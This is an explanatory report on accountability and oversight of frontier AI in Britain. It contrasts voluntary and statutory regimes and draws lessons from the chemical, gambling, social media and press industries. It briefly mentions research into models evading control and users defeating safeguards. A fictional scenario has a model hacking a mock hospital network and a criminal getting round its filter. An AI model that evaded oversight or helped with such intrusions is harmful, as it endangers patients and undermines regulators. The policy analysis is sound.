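# Accountability and oversight of advanced AI under light-touch and statutory regulation

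## Accountability, oversight, and the two kinds of regime

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Policymakers use the term "deployers" for other organisations that put these models to use, such as a hospital that uses one to summarise patient notes. Governments hope the technology will bring large economic gains but fear some of its uses. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed cyberattacks, chemical weapons, disinformation and a loss of human control among the dangers. It also said that the companies building the most advanced systems did most of the testing themselves, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

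Governments have supervised developers of advanced AI in two broad ways. A light-touch regime relies on existing law, guidance and voluntary agreements, with few or no duties specific to AI. A statutory regime relies on legislation written for AI, with set duties, powers and penalties. The European Union has chosen a statutory regime, while Britain has kept a light-touch one for frontier models, though its ministers have stated conditions for ending it. A government tightens a regime when it turns something left to a company's discretion into an obligation that someone else can enforce. People who argue over whether to tighten a regime usually appeal to "accountability" and "oversight", but opposing sides often mean different things by both words.

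### The parts of accountability

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

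Each part excludes something that often passes for accountability. The forum has to be a particular person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. A developer that publishes a long safety document on its website has been transparent, which helps any forum that later questions it, but it has not yet accounted to anyone. The explanation has to concern conduct, so publicity material does not count. The actor also has to feel obliged to come forward. Bovens allowed this obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as in voluntary audits, so a company's promise to a government can meet this requirement.

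Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some hold that reporting, debate and judgment are enough. Bovens thought that the possibility of a penalty, even if nobody imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. But he avoided the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody and still obtain redress for complainants. His "consequences" range from fines and criminal penalties to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. A purely voluntary AI regime can hold a developer to account if bad publicity counts as a consequence, at least where the developer has a reputation it wants to protect, but not if only a fine or a ban counts.

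Bovens, writing about public bodies in the European Union, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. Courts often get round this by holding the organisation itself responsible. The problem is worse with AI because the people involved belong to several organisations, since one company trains the model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, concluded that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot a risk.

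### Oversight before, during and after release

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, although an actor who expects hard questions may behave better in advance. Oversight, which is broader, is the means by which an outside body learns what a developer is doing, checks it and can intervene. It can begin long before any harm occurs.

Before release, oversight means examining a model while the developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally. The overseer wants to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards work and whether the company can contain it. At release, oversight concerns whether the developer should release the model, to which customers and with what restrictions. After release, the overseer watches for misuse, accidents and changes in what the model can do, and may want it restricted or withdrawn.

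The last of these powers depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, nobody can reliably recall the copies. For such open-weight models, nearly all the useful oversight has to happen before release.

### Who can enforce a rule, and how much it asks

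Whether a duty has legal force is a separate question from how much it requires of a company, but people tend to treat "voluntary" as meaning lenient and "statutory" as meaning strict.

A statute can impose almost no obligations. Japan's AI law, for example, has no penalties. Rough (2026) describes a smaller British example in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. By October 2026 they had not used that power, so it placed no obligations on developers.

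A voluntary agreement, on the other hand, can be very demanding. *The Indian Express* reported in October 2026 that developers had given the British government's testers access to models before deployment (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). An unreleased model is among the most commercially sensitive things a developer owns. That month, Britain's voluntary arrangements were therefore more demanding for frontier developers than its new statutory power.

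A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no one can legally enforce, so it holds only as long as keeping it suits the company. Even a weak statute gives a later government something to build on, because ministers can fill in regulations faster than Parliament can pass a new act. A government can therefore do well at making a regime demanding today but badly at keeping it demanding when a developer has a strong reason to resist, or the reverse.

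### Six functions that any regime assigns

Under any regime, somebody has to be responsible for six jobs. The table compares two pure types of regime. The voluntary column describes a country with no AI-specific duties, where general law still applies. The statutory column follows the design that a House of Commons committee proposed in November 2026 after finding ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It relies on the summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The design is a recommendation and has no legal force.

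| Function | Purely voluntary regime | Fully statutory regime |
|---|---|---|
| Setting risk limits | Each developer, in its own safety policy | Ministers, accountable to Parliament, on technical advice |
| Gaining access to models | Government or private testers, if the developer agrees | Independent evaluators with a legal right to meaningful access |
| Verifying safety claims | The developer, plus any outsiders it invites | A body the developer does not control, when the regulator requires it |
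| Receiving incident reports | Whomever the developer chooses to tell | An authority that the developer must tell, about near misses as well as harm |
| Stopping a release | The developer alone | The regulator, which can delay, prohibit or suspend |
| Compensating victims | Whoever is liable under general law, often the deployer | Whoever the AI statute makes liable along the supply chain |

Actual regimes combine features from both columns, and a function in one row can achieve little without those in the adjacent rows. For example, testers with excellent access but no power to stop a release can only warn, while a regulator with that power but no access would have to act on the developer's word. Risk limits come first in the table because verifiers need a standard to check against. The Society for Computers & Law recorded evidence given to the Commons committee that companies apply different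 safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

The committee left the limits to ministers because it regarded how much risk a society accepts as a political decision, which evaluators can inform but should not make. It also wanted the new regulator to be separate from the government's existing testing body. A practical argument for separating them is that a company may show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But the people who understand a model best then have to persuade someone else to act.

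### The AI Security Institute

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It evaluates advanced AI systems, carries out safety research and passes information between companies, governments and researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set the limits of its role at the start. AISI is not a regulator, does not determine regulation, does not declare any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. techUK (2024), a trade association for the technology industry, quoted AISI's description of itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight".

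The AI Security Institute is well equipped by the standards of government research. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in *The Straits Times*. The institute's researchers study, among other things, how much a model helps with cyberattacks, how easily users can defeat its safeguards, and whether the model can evade attempts to control it.

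AISI has money and skill, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that it has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. The committee added that Britain's regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release that poses unacceptable risks. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

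AISI therefore provides oversight, and by most accounts does it well, but it is not a complete forum in Bovens's sense because it can question a developer and form a view but cannot impose consequences. Bovens noted that the consequences may come from elsewhere. Audit offices, for example, commonly expose mismanagement and leave parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency at fault. AISI could play the auditor's part, but in Britain this arrangement has two weaknesses. First, AISI cannot publish all its results, because they often contain sensitive material, so Parliament and the public may never learn that there is a problem to raise. Second, a minister who receives an alarming result has no frontier AI statute under which to hold the model back.

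### What a select committee can do

Parliament conducts its own scrutiny through select committees, groups of members who take evidence on a subject and make recommendations. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the House of Commons has one for each government department. Each of these committees has up to 11 members, examines the department's spending, policies and administration, and chooses its own inquiries. Committees in the House of Lords look into broader subjects, and joint committees draw members from both Houses.

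A committee can collect written evidence, question witnesses in public, appoint specialist advisers and publish its findings. Few other British bodies could have arranged the public exchange that the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held on 13 October 2026. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials.

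A parliamentary committee's powers to compel witnesses are much weaker than the setting suggests. PSA Parliaments (2018), a group of academics who study legislatures, explained that senior civil servants have to appear but ministers may refuse. Outsiders who fail to attend might be in contempt of Parliament, but the law is unclear. An article in *PoliticsHome* (2022) described a series of defiant witnesses who had shown that the committees' powers "had no teeth". A summons is even harder to enforce against an executive who lives abroad, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

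A select committee cannot fine a company, order access to a model, stop a release or change the law. The government has undertaken to reply to a committee's report within two months where possible, though it may ask the committee for longer. It must answer the recommendations but need not accept them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, so the two months end on 18 January 2027. Because the duty to reply falls on ministers, a select committee is a proper accountability forum for the government but only an informal one for a developer, whose main penalty is embarrassment.

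### One dangerous finding under both regimes

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkspur, plans to release a model in three weeks. Its own testers give the model the address of a mock hospital network and no other help. The model breaks in and copies the patient records in 6 of 20 attempts. Larkspur's managers add a filter that blocks such requests, which they believe is enough. A software firm is waiting to build the model into a product for hospitals.

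Under the voluntary regime, only Larkspur's own staff are certain to learn of the result. AISI may learn of it if Larkspur has an agreement with AISI and hands over this model in time, because AISI's testers might then discover the ability themselves. Whether Larkspur also shares its internal results depends on what it has promised. Nobody outside Larkspur can require it to hand over the evidence before release. AISI can request the evidence, and a select committee can call the chief executive to a hearing, but only if somebody has alerted the committee to the issue. AISI can advise delay and a minister can telephone the company, but the decision stays with Larkspur, which releases the model on schedule.

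A month later a criminal gets round the filter and uses the model to break into a real hospital. The patients whose records leak will probably blame the hospital first, and the hospital will probably blame the software firm. Existing British law applies mainly when someone deploys an AI system, and Larkspur's contract may have passed the liability to its customers. Larkspur may have to face a committee and some bad headlines. No public body is accountable for the model's release, because none had a say in it.

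Under the statutory regime, Larkspur has to substantiate its safety claims before release, so the regulator learns of the 6 break-ins through that assessment. A duty to report incidents might not have covered them, because they happened on a mock network during a planned test and a company could argue that they were neither an incident nor a near miss. The regulator can require independent evaluators to repeat the test with the filter switched on and try to defeat it. If they succeed, the regulator can delay the release until Larkspur has a better safeguard.

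Much then depends on how ministers have worded the limit. A limit on what the model can do would block Larkspur's model with or without a filter, while a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards would allow it if the evaluators could not get past the filter. If the regulator allows the release and the hospital attack happens anyway, the statute determines what Larkspur and the software firm each owe. Larkspur also answers to the regulator for the accuracy of its evidence, and Parliament can ask ministers why the regulator was satisfied. Part of the responsibility has moved to the state, which may be one reason for a government to hesitate before taking these powers.

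Under the statute, the regulator still depends on Larkspur's honesty. Managers who wanted to hide the 6 break-ins could leave them out of the assessment, and the regulator's best chance of learning about them would be an independent retest or an employee willing to speak. The statute also gives the regulator limited power over foreign companies. If Larkspur is a Californian company, a British regulator can keep the model out of British hospitals' software but cannot stop Larkspur from training it or selling it elsewhere. And if Larkspur publishes the weights in California, the criminal can download them and attack a British hospital that never bought the product.

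## Before 2023: voluntary regimes in theory and in other industries

Long before frontier AI existed, governments had to decide how far to trust companies that promised to regulate themselves. Scholars developed theories about when self-regulation works, and researchers tested some of these theories on American polluters. Britain replaced voluntary arrangements with law in gambling and online safety, and tried to put legal pressure on newspapers but largely failed.

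### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote *Responsive Regulation* (1992) to end a stale argument between supporters of strict state regulation and supporters of deregulation. They thought both sides misunderstood companies. Some executives obey a rule only when it is profitable, most usually obey because it is the law, and the same person may do either on different days. Calculating firms will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion, while a regulator that relies mostly on punishment will alienate firms that meant to behave well.

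Ayres and Braithwaite proposed using both in a fixed order. The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up a step whenever the firm refuses to comply. In their example, a warning letter comes next, then a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. They drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end in the wide layer at the bottom. They took the idea from "tit-for-tat", a strategy in game theory that cooperates first, retaliates when the other side cheats and forgives once the cheating stops.

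They had several reasons for putting persuasion first. Persuasion is cheap, whereas a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute "will spend more time in court than in mines". Heavy punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more detailed rules. In industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, regulators have to rely on persuasion anyway.

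Inspectors who used persuasion also learned more than those who behaved like police officers. In the coal mine and nursing home inspections Braithwaite watched, managers sometimes took the inspector aside to point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix.

Persuasion needs the threat of tougher sanctions behind it, however, because a firm can otherwise save money by negotiating for as long as possible. Delay no longer saves money if it leads to heavier penalties and more frequent inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a range of sanctions worked better than a single severe one. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a station off the air will almost never do so, and the station knows it. An AI regulator whose only power was to ban a model that millions of people use would have the same problem.

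A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Its lowest layer is self-regulation. Above that is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. The top two layers are ordinary state rules, with punishment at the regulator's discretion in the third layer and automatic in the fourth. The government tells the industry that it prefers the lowest layer but is willing to move up. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that self-regulation is less likely to work without that willingness.

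The evidence for the theory was suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague had found a group of agencies that hardly ever used their huge powers, such as a central bank that could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite called them "benign big guns", but admitted that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite had likewise offered the idea as a possibility. He cites later studies in support on a page of his own website, *Responsive regulation*, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. Regulators have nevertheless found gradual escalation hard to carry out.

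Some agencies rely on little more than an appearance of power, which lasts until a determined company goes to court. Ayres and Braithwaite described Keith Hawkins's research on British water pollution inspectors, who won cooperation by making prosecution sound inevitable and terrible, although the actual fines were tiny.

Britain's oversight of frontier AI has a bottom layer, in which AISI tests models by agreement, and very little above it. The closest substitute for the missing layers is the possibility that Parliament will pass a law, so how much a company does voluntarily depends partly on how seriously it takes that possibility.

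### Volunteering to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this calculation. Citizens who want a stricter law must spend time and money organising and campaigning for it. A company can deter them by cleaning up in advance, until a campaign for more is no longer worth the trouble. This differs from the usual way of keeping a rival out of a market, which is to make life harder for the rival, because the clean-up leaves the company's likely opponents better off.

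A single inequality captures the core of the idea, though it is a simplification that leaves out most of the published model. Let c be the cost of the voluntary measure and L the cost to the firm of the law it fears. Let p₀ be the chance of that law if the firm does nothing, and p₁ the chance if it volunteers. A firm that does nothing expects to lose p₀L. A firm that volunteers pays c for certain and still expects to lose p₁L. It therefore gains by volunteering when

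c < (p₀ − p₁)L

Suppose the law would cost the firm £100 million, and volunteering would cut the chance of it from 40% to 10%. The firm will spend up to £30 million on volunteering. Now suppose a new minister with no interest in the subject takes office, so the chance of a law is only 15% even if the firm does nothing. If volunteering would still reduce it to 10%, the firm will spend no more than £5 million, even though the law would still cost just as much and the harm that prompted the debate may be as serious as ever.

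The firm also stops at £5 million when a law looks almost certain and volunteering would only cut the chance from 95% to 90%. It may then prefer to spend its money on influencing the law's text. Companies offer most when a law is likely but they can still avert it. Ministers can shift these chances by what they say in public, as the British government did when it later stated its tests for legislating on AI.

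The inequality contains no term for harm. A firm gains from anything that makes a law less likely, whether or not it makes anybody safer, so a well-publicised promise may serve it as well as an expensive safeguard. Each firm also has less reason to act alone when the threatened law would fall on a whole industry. If five equal firms would share the £100 million, the fall from 40% to 10% is worth only £6 million to each. None would pay for a £20 million measure alone, although together they would gain from it, and each would prefer that the other four paid.

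Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their theory in American data on toxic chemicals. They took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases where membership grew. The measure is indirect, since a rise in membership might also reflect pressure from customers or employees.

A voluntary agreement can also be a sign that the threat of regulation is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these schemes as a cheap way to head off clumsy regulation. Lyon showed that governments may instead use them because political opposition has ruled out a tax, in which case the schemes are weak tools. Observers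 therefore cannot tell which kind of agreement a government has obtained from the companies' signatures alone.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry provided one of the best tests of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

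The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but did not specify how much they had to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for doing so.

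*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the rest of the industry. It used the emissions that American factories must report to the federal Environmental Protection Agency, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Most were large, and together they owned about a third of the facilities.

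Members were on average dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox estimated the difference in improvement at 0.045 points a year on their scale of relative performance, on which firms' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. The difference was small but statistically significant. Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members.

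The result does not prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and the study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. The study better supports their conclusion that members did not improve faster than other firms, and the programme's supporters needed to show that they did.

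Their explanation was that members shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think as well as by reducing pollution. A company with poor practices could join and benefit from the good name while doing little to improve, because outsiders could not easily tell it from the other members. The same could happen if AI developers all signed similar safety commitments that nobody outside the companies could check.

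The American nuclear industry did better with a similar arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cited a study in which Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with fewer companies, which competed less, and it had the backing of a strong public regulator. It twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a firm and impose sanctions.

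The chemical industry later accepted an outside check that its original scheme had lacked. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The trade association, rather than a public authority, imposed this check.

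### When firms follow through on their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that direct threats do not simply produce the best behaviour, even if sanctions make promises more credible. The study covered American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-regulation under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and the study examined which of these facilities went on to improve their compliance.

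Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, which fits the argument for informed outsiders. But they were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to follow through.

The inequality above predicts when a company will volunteer, but not whether it will keep its promise, so it does not explain the finding about threats. Signing may relieve the pressure on a threatened company, leaving it less reason to follow through. Alternatively, the unthreatened facilities may have been more conscientious to begin with, rather than behaving better because they were not threatened. The study did not assign threats at random, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

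Ayres and Braithwaite had anticipated part of this result. They thought the possibility of punishment should stay in the background, because executives who feel a regulator treats them as crooks stop asking what they ought to do and ask only what they can get away with. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. On this evidence, a government that obtains a promise from AI developers by threatening a law would still need to inspect them closely to find out whether they had kept it.

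### The gambling levy

For years, Britain's gambling operators were expected to pay towards the treatment of gambling addiction but could largely choose how much. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy on licensed operators, but ministers did not use it for almost twenty years. Operators instead gave money to charities, mainly GambleAware and its predecessors. Operators' licences required them to contribute something but set no minimum. GambleAware asked each operator for 0.1% of what it kept after paying out winnings, but some operators gave only token amounts.

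The largest companies offered more when the political risk rose. In 2018 the government announced it would cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the high-speed gambling machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. The opposition Labour Party was also calling for a compulsory levy. In 2019 five of the biggest operators promised to raise their contributions tenfold, to 1%, by 2023. This is roughly what the economic model predicts, but it did not solve the problem of smaller operators paying little.

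It also did not answer a second objection, that the industry should not fund its own critics and clinics at its own discretion. In 2022 NHS England announced it would stop accepting money from GambleAware, after patients expressed unease about industry-funded services and clinicians raised conflicts of interest. A Conservative government promised a statutory levy in its 2023 white paper, *High Stakes*, and a Labour government brought it into force in April 2025. Operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1%, depending on the type of gambling, and public bodies control the money.

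The change resulted from uneven payment and doubts about independence that built up over several years, not from a single scandal. Ministers could act fairly easily because the power already existed and they needed only to make regulations. Every operator also already held a British licence that it could not risk losing.

### Online safety

Social media companies did not need a licence. To protect children online, British governments in the 2010s relied mainly on codes and companies' promises, alongside general criminal law. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required ministers to publish a code of practice for social media platforms, but the platforms did not have to follow it.

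In May 2018 the Culture Secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the government would legislate. He told the BBC that only four of the 14 companies he had invited to discuss the problem had come, and that this had strengthened his case for a law. The 2019 *Online Harms White Paper* proposed a legal duty of care and an independent regulator, on the grounds that voluntary action had been too slow and inconsistent.

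By then the public knew of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had taken her own life in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father began speaking publicly about the platforms in January 2019. In 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. The case gave ministers and campaigners an identifiable victim and, eventually, an official finding about cause, which people who warn about future harm rarely have.

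The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The first main duties, on illegal content, took effect in March 2025, almost seven years after Hancock's announcement. Two successive parties in government had kept going because the companies had refused to engage and the public had connected a later death with their products.

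### The press after Leveson

Newspapers had a bigger scandal than either of those industries and escaped most of the consequences. In July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that journalists at the *News of the World* had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The *News of the World* closed within days. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, set up a public inquiry under a judge, Sir Brian Leveson. In November 2012 Leveson reported that the industry's own complaints body had failed. He proposed a new independent self-regulator and a law providing for checks that it met minimum standards.

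Cameron objected to writing press regulation into law. The main parties compromised in 2013 on a royal charter, a formal instrument of the Crown, which created a panel to assess press regulators. Parliament added a financial incentive to join an approved regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a newspaper that had not joined one could have to pay both sides' legal costs in cases such as libel, even if it won.

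Most national newspapers refused to take part. Many joined a new body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which did not seek approval, while *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* kept their own complaints systems. Section 40 could not take effect until a minister activated it, and no minister did. In March 2018 Hancock announced that the government would repeal section 40 and would not hold the planned second part of the inquiry. Two months later he promised to legislate for social media. Parliament repealed section 40 in the Media Act 2024.

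The publishers had a serious argument of principle. Journalists hold governments to account, so a government with influence over press regulation may be tempted to use it. Even some of the industry's critics thought it unjust to make a newspaper pay the other side's costs in a case it had won. The publishers were also unusually powerful, because politicians wanted their support and newspapers could campaign against the measure in their own pages. Since they refused together, ministers had to either fight them publicly or back down.

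Section 40 resembled one of the upper layers of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that the newspapers correctly guessed that ministers would never use it. The power to impose a gambling levy went unused for longer, but ministers eventually used it because opposition to a levy weakened over time, while the newspapers' opposition to section 40 did not. For AI developers, the press case suggests that even a severe scandal may not be enough to make ministers use such a power if the companies stay united and ministers believe they need those companies.

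### How far the comparison applies to AI

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the chemical industry or social media. This should make self-regulation easier, as it did among nuclear operators, because each company can watch the others. But nuclear operators competed little, whereas AI developers compete intensely and may gain a great deal from releasing a model first. A government that hopes for investment from three or four companies may also be reluctant to penalise one of them. And with only a handful of developers, researchers cannot repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members and non-members, so a failing scheme would be harder to identify.

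Rapid technological change strengthens the argument for persuasion, since a detailed rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. But a regulator also needs time to notice a broken promise, give a warning and move up the enforcement pyramid. Britain took seven years to move from promising online safety duties to enforcing them, and an AI developer may release several generations of model in that time. Parliament can shorten the delay by granting powers in advance, as it did for the gambling levy.

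The threat of a British law is weaker against companies based abroad. In the inequality, L cannot be much greater than the value of the British market to the company, because a foreign developer can leave if it finds the law too costly, whereas a bookmaker with British customers has little choice but to comply. The Online Safety Act partly addresses this problem by basing fines on worldwide revenue, but a regulator must still collect them from companies abroad.

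The most serious difference is that some harms from AI could be irreversible. Under tit-for-tat, a firm can cheat once before the regulator responds. That is tolerable when the result is a month of excess pollution, but much less so if the first failure could be a large cyberattack or the release of a dangerous model's weights, which no later penalty could undo. In all three British cases, the pressure for law followed harm. Some of the Australian "benign big guns", the regulators of medicines and motor vehicles, did not have to wait for the first injury because they could refuse a product before it reached the market, however much the company had spent developing it.

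## 2023 to mid-2024: Britain's light-touch approach and its tests for legislating

Britain's 2023 plan for regulating AI gave nobody a new power to keep a dangerous product off the market. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the plan on 29 March, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. It was a white paper, a statement of policy that often comes before a bill. Over the next 14 months, frontier developers made voluntary promises, and ministers stated the conditions on which they would consider replacing such promises with law.

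### Five principles and no new regulator

The plan in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) rested on five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably, and the organisations behind them should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions as far as the risk requires.
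- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
- **Accountability and governance:** someone should clearly be responsible at each stage of supplying and using a system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles placed no legal duty on companies. Ministers asked existing regulators to interpret them in their own fields, using the powers they already had. Under the fourth principle, "accountability" meant that organisations were expected to take suitable measures to make their systems work properly. That wording doesn't require anyone to answer to anyone else, so it lacks the forum at the centre of Bovens's definition. A regulator could act as the forum, but only if its existing powers covered the company.

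The UK government illustrated the plan with a fictional recruitment agency whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some of them. The equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies already had an interest in such a firm. Ministers would encourage them to write joint guidance on what to tell applicants, how to look for bias and how rejected candidates could complain. The guidance would make existing law easier for the agency to follow but would give rejected candidates no new rights.

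Ministers decided against a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and would probably conflict with the existing ones. A central team inside government would instead monitor the system, keep a register of AI risks and look for gaps between regulators.

They also postponed the one legal change they had in mind, a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. The duty would have required regulators to show that they had considered each principle, but they could still have concluded that their sector needed no action. It would still have helped, because some regulators had told ministers that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all. The UK government expected to introduce the duty when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary version was working.

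### The case for waiting

The government's best argument was that the danger from an AI system depends mostly on what people use it for. A chatbot poses little risk when it summarises a long article, but could injure someone when it gives medical advice. A law that classed the technology as dangerous would burden both uses equally. A medical regulator already understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, while a general AI regulator would have to learn the risks in medicine, banking, transport and every other field.

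Ministers also had good reason to doubt that they could write a sensible law in 2023. Foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and others adapt to many tasks, were new enough that researchers disagreed about how they worked and what they could do. A statute would have written one guess into law, whereas a regulator can revise guidance without going back to Parliament. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. Delay in using AI also harms people, and regulators told the UK government that a proper risk assessment should count the harm from failing to use it, for example in health care or heavy industry.

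This reasoning suits the recruitment agency, which operates in Britain under regulators with real powers, much better than it suits the developer of a frontier model. The UK government acknowledged that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. It still considered specific action premature, but raised the possibility of making developers report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or processing power. Compute is much easier to measure than data or talent, though ministers noted that the measure would become less useful if powerful models became widely available as open source.

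Waiting also makes sense only if Parliament can act quickly once the evidence arrives. The slow progress of the online safety law suggested that it could not, despite ministers' confidence.

By February 2024 ministers had conceded that their approach might miss significant risks from the most capable models and leave the companies that built them unaccountable. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the formal response to comments on the white paper, illustrated the accountability problem with a fictional case. An accountancy firm buys a tool for shortlisting job applicants from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model. The model learned from biased employment records, and a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, and in limited circumstances the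 software company, but it would struggle to hold the developer liable.

### What frontier developers promised

The first of three sets of promises came in July 2023, when the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and publish their systems' abilities and limits. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best already available. No company had to name a level of risk at which it would hold a model back.

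The British government built on these commitments before the AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Michelle Donelan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and according to the government all seven did so before the summit. Her department also published a guide to nine safety practices. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company plans how it will manage the risks of more capable models before it builds them.

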